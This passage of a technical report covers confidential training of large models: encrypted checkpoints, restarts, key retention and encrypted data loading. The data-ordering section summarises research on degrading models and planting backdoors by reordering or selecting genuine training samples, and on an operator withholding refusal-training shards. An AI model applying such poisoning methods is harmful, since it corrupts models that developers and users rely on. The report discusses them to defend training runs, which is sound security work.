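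How closely the values should agree depends on whether the layout has changed. When ByteDance resumed a 175-billion-parameter model on an unchanged layout, Wan and colleagues found exactly the same loss before and after. After a layout change, they report only that the loss curve continued smoothly, so the test needs some tolerance in that case.

Comparing hashes of the weights across data-parallel copies is another useful check. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* says this check exposed a bug in the checkpointing code that left one process with optimizer settings in a different number format from the other processes.

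The run shouldn't save before the test passes, because if the state is faulty, the broker would still record it as the latest checkpoint. The first step after a restart is unusually slow. At Meta it could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, so a timeout meant for normal steps could stop a healthy restart.

### Why restarting can need more decryption than saving needs encryption

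Chen and colleagues measured how much each ByteDance host read at start-up:

| Job | Saved per checkpoint | Read at start-up | Ratio | Time to read | Read rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text | 11.21 GB | 688 GB | 61 | 138 s | 5.0 GB/s |
| Large text | 7.03 GB | 607 GB | 86 | 110 s | 5.5 GB/s |
| Small multimodal | 1.40 GB | 351 GB | 251 | 300 s | 1.2 GB/s |
| Large multimodal | 5.84 GB | 374 GB | 64 | 139 s | 2.7 GB/s |
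| Multimodal "omni" | 13.93 GB | 1,134 GB | 81 | 107 s | 10.6 GB/s |

The difference arises because the run saves only one copy of the state that many GPUs share, but each of those GPUs needs it at a restart.

If the large text job used encrypted checkpoints, each host would have to verify and decrypt 606.57 GB in 109.79 seconds, or about 5.5 GB/s, to avoid slowing the restart. That is 12 to 24 times the rate at which the example's hosts encrypt while saving. At the speed per core that Tensorizer's documentation gives, this work would occupy four or five processor cores. The GPU driver would then have to encrypt the data again to send it to the GPUs.

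In the example run, the amount of data each host needs depends on the layout. If each copy of the full training state is spread across 32 hosts and the run holds 32 copies, each host needs 437 GB. If the run instead keeps 32 copies of the 2-byte weights but divides the optimizer state and the precise weights among all 1,024 hosts, each host needs about 74 GB.

With 32 full copies, the hosts would read 448 TB if each host fetched everything it needed. At 233 GB/s, the rate the example needs for saving, this would take 32 minutes. The method is practical for ByteDance because its storage system reads at up to 10 TB/s, according to Wan and colleagues.

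Lockwood expects a run to read one copy of the checkpoint, which would take one minute with the example's storage, and then broadcast it. That fits his finding that reading puts less strain on storage than writing, but each host still has to receive the same amount of data.

### Hot files

At ByteDance, one multimodal job took 751 seconds to start, including 300 seconds to download its checkpoint. During one debugging session, developers restarted a job four times in 111 minutes and spent 18% of that time on downloads.

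In a test with 2,048 GPUs, Chen and colleagues traced the delay to a small number of heavily read files. The busiest 5% accounted for 39% of the peak load. Some contained metadata that every process reads, and others contained tensors that many GPUs share, such as the embeddings, which represent each word or word fragment as a list of numbers. The storage system normally keeps three copies of each file, which is too few for hundreds of simultaneous readers.

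Before the start-up rush, the training software gives the storage system the number of readers each file will have. The storage system divides this by the number of readers one copy can safely serve, makes the resulting number of copies, and deletes them after start-up. Making copies after the rush begins doesn't help, because the rush lasts only tens of seconds and copying adds traffic. With 128 copies of the most heavily read files, loading time fell from 38.48 to 22.78 seconds (40.8%).

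This works on encrypted files without giving the storage system a key. The operator learns which files many GPUs share, but it could see that from the reads anyway. The manifest need not be a hot file if the lead process decrypts it and distributes the plans.

### Which hosts should decrypt

Several tools already avoid repeated reads from storage. NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.two_stage* describes loading one copy of the data on as few nodes as possible and broadcasting it. NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.fully_parallel* documents an option that divides the reading among a group of processes, which then exchange the tensors. For the Laguna models, one group of hosts fetches the checkpoint and broadcasts the weights directly between machines, because the cloud storage service limits the request rate.

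In a confidential run, the hosts must encrypt anything they send each other. The table shows the effect of this on the example with 32 full copies of the state.

| Method | Read from storage | Each host decrypts | Each host encrypts for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every host reads all it needs | 448 TB | 437 GB | Nothing |
| 32 hosts read one copy, and each host passes its part along a chain | 14 TB | 437 GB | 437 GB, except at the end of the chain |
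| Each host reads and decrypts a small share, then exchanges it | 14 TB | 437 GB | 424 GB |
| Each host reads a small share and forwards the ciphertext | 14 TB | 437 GB | Nothing |

Having a few hosts decrypt the checkpoint reduces the load on storage but not on the processors, because those hosts must encrypt the data before sending it and the receiving hosts must decrypt all of it.

The last method looks best, though this is an inference from the amounts involved and nobody appears to have tested it. A host forwards the chunks exactly as they came from storage, and the lead process sends the shard keys separately over protected links. Each receiver checks the original tags itself, so it doesn't have to trust the forwarding host.

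Chen and colleagues rejected exchanging data between hosts because the traffic could disturb other jobs on the same network, and one slow host could delay all the others. The concern about other jobs applies less to a cluster with a single tenant. In tests by Wan and colleagues, also at ByteDance, overlapping the exchange with reading cut the loading time of a 30-billion-parameter model from 75 to 49 seconds.

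### Recovering from hosts that are still running

The fastest way to restart may be to copy the model from GPUs that are still training instead of reading it from storage. Salpekar and colleagues divide a cluster into 10 to 20 groups of GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others continue training. The restarted group copies the current state from the healthy ones and contributes zero to the next update, after which all the groups hold the same weights. The run needs the stored checkpoint only if all the groups stop.

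At 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. With a failure every 18 minutes, the share of time spent on useful training rose from 44% to 80%. In smaller experiments, it had no significant effect on model quality.

This method suits confidential hardware fairly well. The healthy GPUs copy their state to CPU memory, and the new hosts fetch it over HTTP, so adding TLS between attested CVMs would protect the transfer. The operator can't substitute an old checkpoint because the state comes from memory. But Meta's software also uses RDMA to and from the GPUs to exchange training updates between groups. In confidential mode, these updates would have to go through the CPUs.

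If the whole job must stop, hosts that still work can save their state first. *FFTrainer* (2025) does this, but warns that a failure can leave groups one step apart, so the lead process has to check the step numbers before it commits the checkpoint. *Leto* (2026) keeps error-correcting data about the model in memory and updates it piece by piece along with the weights. If a failure interrupts an update, the last committed state can still be recovered.

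### Damage and partial loss

The losses in this table assume a 10-minute interval and a one-minute drain.

| Problem | How it shows | Smallest loss | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn write | Shards exist, but no manifest lists them | Up to 11 minutes of training | The previous complete checkpoint |
| Damaged chunk | One tag fails | None if another copy is good | Read again, try another copy, then go back one checkpoint |
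| Missing shard | The manifest lists a file that storage can't supply | None if another copy exists | The same |
| Local copies with a lost key | The drive works, but the restarted CVM can't decrypt it | About one extra minute on average | The newest checkpoint in shared storage |
| Expired policy | The broker refuses healthy hosts | Waiting time only | Hosts or software that the policy accepts, or an approved policy change |
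| Wrong numbers, saved correctly | All tags pass, but the test step or a comparison between copies fails | Training since the newest good checkpoint | That checkpoint |

Torn writes are common enough to plan for. In *Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS* (2025), all 430 checkpoints were unusable after the program crashed while writing them without precautions. Borrill calculates that if each of 4,000 parts has a 99.99% chance of reaching storage, all of them will reach it only 67% of the time. This is too pessimistic for a real run because it ignores retries.

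A failed tag shows which 1 MiB chunk is damaged, but not whether a faulty disk or the operator caused the damage. The host should read the chunk again, preferably from another storage server, and report the failure. If no good copy exists, the run loses another ten minutes by going back one checkpoint.

A run can lose less by giving up exact recovery. *LayerCheck* (2026) restores each layer from its newest available copy, even if the copies come from different steps. It does this only in post-training, the shorter stage after the main training. Borrill objects that an optimizer can't take a valid step from such a mixture. *All is Not Lost* (2025) replaces a lost group of layers with a weighted average of the neighboring groups, but can't do this if two adjacent groups are missing.

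A confidential run should use either method only as a last resort and with the owner's approval. Otherwise, an operator could make the run resume from a mixture of steps by deleting selected shards.

If a host encrypted its drive with a random key held only in memory, its local copies are unreadable after a reboot. Little work is lost, because shared storage usually has the same checkpoint. About 10% of failures happen during the drain to shared storage, and only those send the run back another ten minutes. The bigger drawback is that the hosts must read everything from shared storage. To avoid both problems, hosts can encrypt local copies with the checkpoint's own shard keys, and the lead process can store the wrapped checkpoint key before the drain starts.

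An expired policy, such as a firmware minimum that the hosts don't yet meet, doesn't damage the checkpoint, but it delays the restore, and each hour of delay wastes 8,192 GPU-hours. The owner should test planned policy changes on the spare hosts first. The check should stay on during an outage, because switching it off would give the operator a reason to cause outages.

### Checkpoints with wrong numbers

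If a calculation error corrupts parameters before a checkpoint is encrypted, decryption restores the corrupted values. Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions of a 32,000-GPU job, 5.5% of the total, to numerical errors or silent data corruption, and traced them to seven hosts. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million.

In *SCOUT*, Wang (2026) proposes keeping a verified checkpoint as well as the latest one. During training, GPUs that hold the same part of the model repeat selected calculations on the same input, and the software identifies any GPU whose result differs from the majority. A checkpoint becomes verified only after a full cycle of later checks finds no error.

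The run restores the verified checkpoint after a confirmed numerical error or if a machine is unreachable, and the latest checkpoint if a GPU was only slow. After other failures, the full set of checks is repeated before a checkpoint is chosen. This method restored the right state in all of Wang's recovery tests, but these used at most 16 GPUs and errors that he introduced in software. The method can also miss an error that happens only once.

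Restarting from an earlier checkpoint conflicts with a broker that accepts only the latest one. The training software could report each verified checkpoint to the broker, which could then allow restarts from it under a standing rule and log the reason for each. Otherwise, two engineers would have to approve every restart from an earlier checkpoint.

### Evaluation clusters and other readers

Evaluation clusters, often in another data center, also need checkpoints. Over 30 days, ByteDance ran 3,589 evaluations of 19 training jobs and found 156 serious regressions. One evaluation could take more than four hours, including about two hours to fetch and merge the shards, because the software requested thousands of small tensors one at a time over a long-distance link.

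Chen and colleagues had the storage system copy the shards in bulk before the evaluation started, which cut merging time by 76%. The GPU time wasted because of slow data fell from 16,800 to 4,000 hours per regression. Bulk copying would help an encrypted run even more, because most tensors in the checkpoint they examined were smaller than 16 KB, and reading one separately would mean fetching a whole 1 MiB chunk.

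ByteDance runs evaluations on older, cheaper hardware. The owner of a confidential run has to evaluate on newer GPUs or on machines it controls, because NVIDIA GPUs from before the Hopper generation have no confidential mode.

An evaluation cluster can be given access in two reasonable ways. The broker can attest the cluster and release the key for one checkpoint, without permission to save new ones. Or a CVM in the training cluster can write a copy of only the weights, encrypted under a separate key. In the example, this copy is 2 TB instead of 14 TB. The evaluation cluster then doesn't receive the optimizer state, and a compromised evaluation machine couldn't use its key to forge training checkpoints. The copy still needs protection as strong as the full checkpoint's, because it contains the whole model.

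*Attestable Audits* (2025) gives a procedure that would fit. The evaluation environment creates a key pair and attests it, and the developer checks the attestation before encrypting the model to the public key. The environment then attests hashes of the model it received and of the compressed version it will test. Attested results would matter to a training run because a bad evaluation can trigger a rollback, so an operator who could forge one could force the run back to an earlier checkpoint.

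### Retention and deletion

*A Practitioner's Guide*, by the storage vendor MinIO, suggests keeping the last three to five checkpoints and occasional milestones. At a 10-minute interval, five checkpoints cover less than an hour. If an evaluation takes four hours, the run would delete every checkpoint from before a problem by the time the evaluation found it. The owner could also keep hourly checkpoints for the last day, which take 336 TB, and daily copies of the weights for 90 days, which take 180 TB. The run should also keep its newest verified checkpoint, however old it is.

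Some developers need more than the latest checkpoint. ByteDance keeps every checkpoint so that it can trace problems later, and moves old ones to cheaper disks. The Laguna developers averaged the ten most recent checkpoints from the last training stage to make their final base model. Developers must keep decryption keys for as long as they keep the checkpoints those keys decrypt.

The owner can't make an operator delete its copies of a checkpoint, but it can make them unreadable by destroying the checkpoint key. If the operator has a copy of the wrapped checkpoint key, this doesn't work until the run key is destroyed too. To delete checkpoints individually, the broker needs a separate wrapping key for each one. The wrapping keys for all 12,960 checkpoints of a 90-day run would take up about 415 KB.

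Deletion is complete only when the key is gone from every broker, every backup and the memory of every machine that used it. Evaluation copies have their own keys, which the owner must destroy separately. If a later manifest reuses a shard from the deleted checkpoint, that manifest also contains the shard's key. Because an erased key can't be recovered, the broker should require two approvals and wait a few days before it erases a milestone's key.

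### Restart drills

MinIO calls recovery one of the least-tested parts of training. A useful drill restores a real checkpoint on spare hosts, with a broker permission that lets the hosts read the run's history but not add to it. The team can then damage a chunk, remove a shard, supply an old manifest, present outdated firmware and take one broker offline. Each fault should produce the expected error and fallback, and the team should time every step.

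Small drills miss problems that appear only at full scale. Meta built a tool that imitates a large training job on ordinary CPUs, replacing the GPU calculations with simple stand-ins. Engineers used it to find that agreeing on which groups were healthy would take 9 seconds with 100,000 GPUs. They reduced this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and later measured the same delay on the GPUs. An owner could similarly rehearse key release and manifest checks for 1,024 hosts on CVMs without GPUs. Checking 8,192 GPU reports at once would still require a trial on the real cluster.

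## Feeding encrypted training data to the run

A restored run reads its training data from the same untrusted storage as its checkpoints. It reads the data continuously, in small pieces from many places. The owner can encrypt the whole dataset before the run starts, so the CVMs only have to decrypt it.

Nobody appears to have published a system that feeds encrypted training data to a confidential run on thousands of GPUs. But ByteDance has described its ordinary data loader in detail, and much of that design would also work on encrypted files.

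### Preparing the dataset

The owner prepares the data in the first four steps, and the hosts use it in the last two.

1. On its own machines or in an attested CVM, the owner cleans the data and tokenizes the text, which turns words and word fragments into numbers.
2. The owner shuffles the samples and packs them into shards of equal size.
3. The owner encrypts each shard in chunks. The associated data for each chunk contains the dataset version, shard number and chunk number.
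4. The owner writes an encrypted index, which lists the location and length of every sample and a hash of every shard, and registers the index's hash with the key broker.
5. The hosts pass attestation, receive the dataset key and copy their encrypted shards to local drives.
6. Worker processes in each CVM read a few steps ahead, check the tags, decrypt the samples and queue them for the GPUs.

ByteDance's multimodal loader stores samples separately from their order. Chen and colleagues describe 20 GB files that hold the raw samples, map files that give each sample's position, and a small file for each training step that lists the samples to read. The loader shuffles the dataset by rewriting only the step files. An encrypted version would have to protect all three kinds of file, because anyone who can edit the step files controls what the model trains on.

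The maps take up about 0.7 TB, too much for every CVM to load and check at startup. With a Merkle tree, a CVM can check only the pieces it needs. The tree is built by hashing each piece of the maps, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until one root hash remains. With 1 MiB pieces, a CVM can check any piece against the root using 20 other hashes, which total 640 bytes.

CVM-Store supports this preparation. A trusted party writes the dataset outside the cloud and later gives the attested CVM the key and a counter value that shows which version is current. Sommer and colleagues took 150 seconds to write 1 TB this way. At that speed, one machine would need 50 minutes for ByteDance's 20 TB text dataset and about ten days for its 6 PB multimodal dataset. The owner would have to divide the larger job among many machines.

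The Parquet file format for tables has built-in encryption. According to Apache Parquet's *Parquet Modular Encryption*, it encrypts each page of a column separately, so a reader can decrypt the footer, find the page it needs and fetch only that page. In the code of Apache Arrow, a library that reads and writes Parquet files, the associated data for a page includes its row group, column and page number. The owner should also set the optional file identifier, which Apache Arrow provides to stop someone from swapping in other data encrypted under the same key.

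Existing loaders that expect an ordinary disk could use dm-crypt with dm-verity, a Linux driver that checks a read-only disk against a tree of hashes. Since the dataset never changes, a fixed root hash prevents the replay that dm-integrity allows. Sommer and colleagues measured reads in a CVM at 4.1 GB/s with disk encryption and 2.5 GB/s with dm-verity, but they didn't test the two together.

Both Lockwood and NVIDIA's *Storage Architecture* suggest staging data on the hosts' local drives. If the example's hosts divided the dataset equally, each would hold 19.5 GB of a 20 TB text dataset or 5.9 TB of a 6 PB multimodal one. At 233 GB/s, copying the text would take about a minute and a half, and copying the multimodal data about seven hours. The staged files should keep their original encryption so that they remain readable after a restart.

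### How large a chunk should be

A CVM can't verify part of a chunk, so it has to read and decrypt the whole chunk even to use one sample. Suppose a sample has 8,192 tokens at 4 bytes each, or 32 KiB, and the dataset is 20 TB. A host that needs 9 MB per step, as in ByteDance's large text job, then reads about 275 samples every 8.27 seconds. If those samples are scattered at random, almost every one comes from a different chunk.

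| Chunk size | Chunks in the dataset | Space for tags | Each host decrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB | 4.9 billion | 78 GB | 1.1 MB/s |
| 32 KiB | 610 million | 9.8 GB | 1.1 MB/s |
| 1 MiB | 19 million | 305 MB | 35 MB/s |
| 64 MiB | 298,000 | 4.8 MB | 2.2 GB/s |

With 64 MiB chunks, a host decrypts about 2,000 times as much data as it uses. If the chunks came from shared storage, the 1,024 hosts would read 2.3 TB/s to supply their GPUs with 1.1 GB/s.

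Very small chunks can also require too many encryptions under one key. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Untrusted Clouds Made Simple* (2020) describes protected files with 4 KB blocks, each encrypted with AES-GCM. At that size, the example dataset would exceed the limit of 2³² encryptions for one key with random nonces. Apache Parquet sets an even lower limit of 2³¹ pages per key, because it encrypts each page's header separately. Small reads are also slower. With one thread, CVM-Store read 2.4 GiB/s in random pieces of 256 KB, compared with about 13 GiB/s from large files.

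The operator can see which chunk a host reads. If each chunk contains one sample, the operator can track when each sample is used throughout the run, even though it can't read any of them. With 1 MiB chunks, which hold 32 samples each, it knows only that the host needed at least one of the 32.

A chunk size of 1 MiB is therefore a good starting point for text. The remaining waste disappears if the host uses every sample in a chunk. Since the owner has already shuffled the samples, a run that goes through the data once can read the chunks in order. On a second pass, each host could read its chunks in a new order and mix the samples from 1,000 of them in a memory buffer, which takes about 1 GB and holds 32,000 samples.

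### How much data the GPUs take in

The published guidelines for storage are far higher than the rates ByteDance measured.

| Source | Text | Images and video |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's five jobs, per host | 0.7 to 1.1 MB/s | 0.7 to 2.6 MB/s |
| NVIDIA's guideline, per host | 1.25 GB/s | 3.91 GB/s |
| NVIDIA's guideline for high-resolution images, per host with 8 GPUs | – | 32 GB/s |

NVIDIA's *High Performance Storage Architecture* gives the figures in the last two rows. The general guideline works out to the same rate per GPU as NVIDIA's B200 design. The third row applies to work such as training self-driving cars, where images may be uncompressed.

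For text, the guideline is about 1,100 times what ByteDance's large job used. NVIDIA notes in its H200 guide that language-processing datasets generally fit in a machine's local cache. For images and video, compression accounts for part of the gap. ByteDance counted compressed files, while Lockwood reads NVIDIA's figures as the rate at which data enters GPU memory.

A host can easily decrypt training data at any of the measured rates. Sommer and colleagues ran AES-256-GCM at 4.2 GB/s in a CVM, probably on one core. At that speed, the large text job would need less than 0.1% of a core, or about 1% with random reads from 1 MiB chunks. A host reading 32 GB/s would need about eight cores. With AEGIS-128X4, a newer authenticated cipher that ran at 26 GB/s in the same test, it would need only one or two.

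### Decoding images and video

Images and video are slow to load because they must be decompressed. In ByteDance's large multimodal job, each host spent an average of 13 milliseconds reading the data for a step and 5.05 seconds decoding, resizing and cropping it. The decoding, resizing and cropping took up 94.4% of the loading time.

Some samples also take much longer than average. In one step, a single 162 MB sample took 41.5 seconds, and all the other hosts waited for it. A ten-minute, 500 MB video took more than two minutes. Chen and colleagues estimate that such differences between hosts waste over 10,000 GPU-hours a day.

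ByteDance moved the decoding to its storage servers, whose processors were often only 20 to 30% busy. Each server reads the step files to see which samples come next and decodes those samples while the GPUs work on the current step. It keeps only the video frames that the model will use, which limits network traffic. If the server is too busy, for example above 80% load, it returns the raw file and the training host decodes it. The change reduced the time GPUs spent waiting by 63.2% and the processor time that training hosts spent on loading by 94%.

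A storage server must read a video to decode it, so using this method unchanged would expose the training data to the operator. The owner of a confidential run has four alternatives.

| Where to decode | Main cost | Who can read the data |
|---|---|---|
| In attested CVMs on the storage servers | The storage servers need TEE hardware | The training and storage CVMs |
| Before the run | 50 to 100 times more storage | The trusted preparation machines and the training CVMs |
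| In a separate attested cluster | Heavy network traffic and extra machines | The training and decoding CVMs |
| In the training CVMs | More processor cores per host | Only the training CVMs |

Decoding the videos before the run would expand the data from 6 PB to 300 to 600 PB. Chen and colleagues rejected this option because of the expansion, and because any change to the image size or number of frames would mean preparing the data again. An owner could instead shrink the videos to the training resolution and compress them again in a format that is quick to decode. That would save processor time without expanding the data as much, but would still fix the resolution in advance.

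They rejected a separate cluster because the decoded data would overload a network that other jobs share. In the example, if each host used 20 MB of compressed data every 18 seconds, the decoded data would total 56 to 113 GB/s. That is less than half the rate of a checkpoint drain, but it would be constant. A dedicated network could probably carry it.

Most owners should first try more processor cores in the training CVMs, because then no other machine needs the dataset key. The sample order is set in advance, so the loader can start decoding long videos early. The two-minute video would cause no delay if a worker began decoding it eight steps ahead. Chen and colleagues also suggest predicting each sample's decoding time from its size, length and format, then dividing the slow samples evenly among the hosts. If the GPUs still have to wait for data, the owner can add attested workers and give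 each one only the keys to the shards it decodes. A worker too busy to decode a sample would return ciphertext instead of a raw file.

### Dropped, repeated and reordered data

The tags prove that each chunk is genuine. They don't prove that the run used every chunk, or that it used them in a random order, and the order can change what a model learns. With a learning rate η and *N* batches, the weights after one pass are approximately:

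θₙ₊₁ ≈ θ₁ − η Σⱼ *g*ⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ *H*ⱼ*g*ₖ  (with *n* = *N*)

Here *g*ⱼ is the gradient for batch *j* at the starting weights, and *H*ⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives. The first sum is the same for any order of the batches, but the last term changes with the order because it combines each batch with all the batches before it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, damaged models by changing only the order of the training data. Their attacker watches the batches during the first pass and trains a small model on them. The attacker then ranks the samples by how badly the small model predicts them and supplies them in a harmful order, such as from easy to hard. An image classifier's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set fell from 90.5% to about 79% when the attacker reordered whole batches, and to 26 to 31% when the attacker sorted individual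 samples into new batches. On a news classification task, reordering whole batches had almost no effect, but sorting the samples reduced accuracy from 91% to 57% in the worst case.

The attacker could also plant a backdoor by choosing genuine samples whose combined gradient resembled the gradient of poisoned samples. The backdoor worked 68% of the time without access to the target model and 91% with it. All these models were small, so the results may not carry over to a language model with a trillion parameters.

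Encryption blocks the main step of this attack, because an operator that sees only ciphertext can't train the small model or rank the samples. The operator can still withhold files. Suppose the owner put all the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in one shard, and the loader skipped unreadable files, as a loader on an ordinary cluster might. If the operator recognized that shard by its name or size, it could keep the model from ever seeing those examples. Shuffling the samples across all the shards makes this targeting much harder.

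The loader should therefore never skip data on its own. If a shard in the index is missing or damaged, the loader should try another copy and, if that fails, stop until the owner approves a change, which the broker records. The hash registered with the broker also prevents the operator from supplying an older version of the whole dataset. ITX is stricter because its compiler fixes every data transfer in advance.

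The sample order should come from a secret random seed, which the checkpoint stores in encrypted form. For each pass over the data, every host derives the same permutation of the samples from the seed and the pass number. The operator then has no step files to edit and can't predict which chunk the run will read next. A run that does use step files, for example to balance decoding times, can list their hashes in the index.

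With a fixed order, the data position is the number of samples the run has trained on since the start. It should exclude samples that workers have read ahead but the GPUs haven't used. A restarted run works out which samples come next from the seed and the position, even with a different number of hosts, so it doesn't need to save and divide the loader's buffers as ByteCheckpoint does.

The position has to be in the same manifest as the weights. If the operator could combine new weights with a position from ten minutes earlier, the run would train on about 73 steps of data a second time. If the operator did this after every failure, the model would train on some samples far more often than others. Restoring an older checkpoint also rereads data, but it doesn't cause this harm because the older weights were saved before the run trained on that data.

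The run can also keep a record of what it used. After each step *t*, the lead process computes

*h*ₜ = SHA256(*h*ₜ₋₁ ‖ *t* ‖ sample numbers)

and saves the result with the checkpoint. The owner can later recompute the whole chain from the seed and the index, and any dropped, repeated or reordered sample gives a different final hash.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) proposes something similar for the public, in which a developer commits to a dataset before training and then proves that every step used only that data. A signature from an attested training program would take far less computation than a mathematical proof of each step, but outsiders would have to trust the hardware. The paper also warns that changing one word in a document completely changes its hash, so a commitment can't show that a dataset excludes close copies of a particular text.

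### What the operator learns from the reads

Like CVM-Store, the procedure above would hide the contents of files but not their sizes or the pattern of reads. File sizes are the easier of the two to hide. If every document had its own file, an operator could compare the file sizes with those of public documents and guess which ones the owner used. With equal 20 GB shards, file sizes reveal only the approximate size of the dataset, and padding the last shard adds at most 0.1% to a 20 TB dataset.

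The size and timing of reads can also reveal something about the samples, since a host that reads 500 MB for one step has probably received a long video. The owner could pad every read to the same size, but if the average read is 20 MB, padding to 500 MB would multiply the traffic by 25. Cutting long videos into clips of similar size during preparation would add much less traffic.

For most runs, the order of reads reveals little beyond how often the run repeats each part of the data. It matters more with differential privacy. Training on a small random sample at each step strengthens the privacy guarantee, because nobody knows whether a particular record was in the sample. If each record has a probability γ of being chosen and a step would otherwise have a privacy loss of ε, Sasy and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Oblivious Sampling Algorithms for Private Data Analysis*, give the reduced loss for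 that step as:

ε′ = ln(1 + γ(*e*^ε − 1))

With γ = 0.01% and ε = 1, the privacy loss for a step falls to about 0.00017, but only if the choice of records stays secret. If the operator sees which records a step used and later obtains the model, the loss for that step is 1 again, almost 6,000 times higher. The training code would still report the smaller number, without warning.

Reading the entire dataset at every step would hide which records the step uses, but if each step samples 0.01% of the data, this means reading 10,000 times as much. Oblivious shuffling is more efficient. *Prochlo* (2017) describes the basic operation. A TEE reads a small batch of encrypted records into private memory, shuffles them, encrypts them again under a different key and writes them back. After enough of these operations, the records are in a random order that an observer can't reconstruct. Each operation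 requires memory traffic, decryption and encryption, and also network traffic if several machines take part.

Sasy and Ohrimenko's method needs two oblivious shuffles and one further scan to prepare all the samples for one pass. In the example, each host would apply this to its 5.9 TB of multimodal data. If a shuffle read and wrote everything only once, this would take about 50 minutes on drives as fast as those in the CVM-Store tests, but real shuffles usually need more than that. At the rate of ByteDance's large multimodal job, one pass over the data would take about two months, so even a full day of shuffling would add little time. The records must all be the same size, which is another reason to cut videos into equal clips.

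Text allows a simpler solution. Each host's share of a 20 TB dataset is 19.5 GB, and a CVM can have far more memory than that. The host can read its whole share into private memory at startup and choose samples there, so the storage operator sees one bulk read but not the sample order. This is an inference from the sizes, and nobody appears to have tested it. This approach also wouldn't stop an attacker who can observe memory accesses through a side channel. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) sets a stricter standard for that case, requiring that neither the memory accesses nor the instructions depend on the secret data.

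### Keys for several data owners

Like ITX, *Citadel* (2021) was designed for several organizations that contribute private data to one model. It ran the code that handled data and the code that updated the model in separate SGX enclaves, so the data owners could inspect the first while the second stayed private. With 32 enclaves, it trained 4.7 to 19.6 times as fast as with one.

*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes Citadel++, a successor to Citadel that uses CVMs and can run on an H100 in confidential mode. Each data owner encrypts its dataset with its own key and uploads it to untrusted storage. The owner then attests a key service running in a TEE and gives it the key and the agreed settings for the training session. The service releases each key only to a CVM that handles that owner's data and has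 the right software and settings.

The data owners no longer need to inspect the developer's code, because Citadel++ runs it in a sandbox. At every step, the system starts the code in a fresh process that has no network access and receives only the samples for that step. It also hides each owner's gradients with random masks. If owner *i* has gradient *g*ᵢ and mask *m*ᵢ, the model update uses:

Σᵢ (*g*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ) = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ + ξ

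A trusted component chooses the masks so that their sum, ξ, is exactly the noise that differential privacy requires. Each masked gradient looks random by itself. Even if the developer and all but one of the data owners collude, they learn only a noisy total.

The largest model in the Citadel++ tests was RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model fine-tuned from existing weights. The sandbox added 3.6% to the time per step for that model. Starting a fresh process for every step might be much harder with a trillion parameters spread over thousands of GPUs. Citadel++ also excludes side channels from its threat model and doesn't hide the order of access.

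The key service deletes the keys after releasing them, so the developer can't secretly start a second session with the same data. But in a long run with four failures a day, every data owner might have to supply its key again after each failure. A broker that records the run's history could instead keep the keys and release them only to a cluster that continues the same run, which would prevent a second session without involving the owners each time.

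Keeping separate files for each owner also lets the operator see whose data the run is using. An attested CVM could hide this by decrypting all the datasets, shuffling them together and encrypting the result under a common key, but an owner that later withdrew could then no longer make its data unreadable by having its key destroyed. It would be better to mix the chunks but leave each one encrypted under its owner's key, and record in the encrypted index which key belongs to which chunk. After a withdrawal, the broker would destroy that owner's key and register a new index without its chunks. The run would then continue with the remaining data, starting from a checkpoint that was not trained on the withdrawn records if the agreement requires it.

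## Measuring what encryption costs when checkpoints are frequent

Training data arrives slowly and steadily, so a host does very little work to decrypt it. A checkpoint produces a lot of data at once, and each host in the example has to move 13.7 GB out of its GPUs, encrypt it and send it to storage before the next checkpoint is due.

A confidential run can lose time for four reasons. The driver encrypts everything that crosses the link between GPU and CVM, the storage cipher takes processor time, data leaving the CVM passes through bounce buffers, and some direct routes between devices stop working. No published test measures all four effects while training a model and saving encrypted checkpoints. The available figures come from inference, from training without checkpoints, and from storage tests without GPUs.

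### Copying the state out of the GPU

Outside confidential mode, a GPU writes directly into pinned memory, which the operating system does not move. In confidential mode, the data goes through the encrypted bounce buffer. In a TDX guest with B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured about 10.7 GB/s for copies from the GPU. The driver uses only about one core per GPU for the cryptography, so extra threads don't help. With 16 threads, copies from the GPU slowed to 9.8 GB/s, and copies to the GPU slowed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s.

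The same paper also gives a much lower figure of 3.5 GB/s for copies to the GPU, compared with 51.6 GB/s in ordinary mode, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Planning for both is safer. Each GPU in the example holds 1.7 GB, which takes 0.17 seconds to copy at 10 GB/s and about half a second at 3.5 GB/s. If training pauses for the copy every 10 minutes, even the slower copy takes less than 0.1% of the time.

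Small transfers perform much worse, because each one has a fixed setup time of 3 to 6 microseconds. The last column uses Asad and Grunseid's measured speeds for the example.

| Size of each transfer | Speed | Time to copy 1.7 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 13 s |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 0.9 s |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 0.24 s |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 0.18 s |

Most tensors in the ByteDance checkpoint described earlier were smaller than 16 KB. Copying such tensors one by one could make a negligible pause long, so a program should first gather them into a large buffer on the GPU.

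The evidence for Hopper GPUs is less direct. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the same encrypted route on the H100 and identifies these transfers as one of the main sources of overhead. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models of 16 to 27 GB in and out of one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because the models loaded faster. This was an inference test, and loading a model moves data in the opposite direction from saving a checkpoint.

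Most other inference results have little bearing on checkpoints. Schambach and colleagues found that an H200 in a TDX guest lost 35 to 63% of its throughput, with smaller losses for larger batches. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34 to 39% on one B200 and found that the software was waiting for a tiny copy to finish after each token. With their patched software, the loss was less than 1%.

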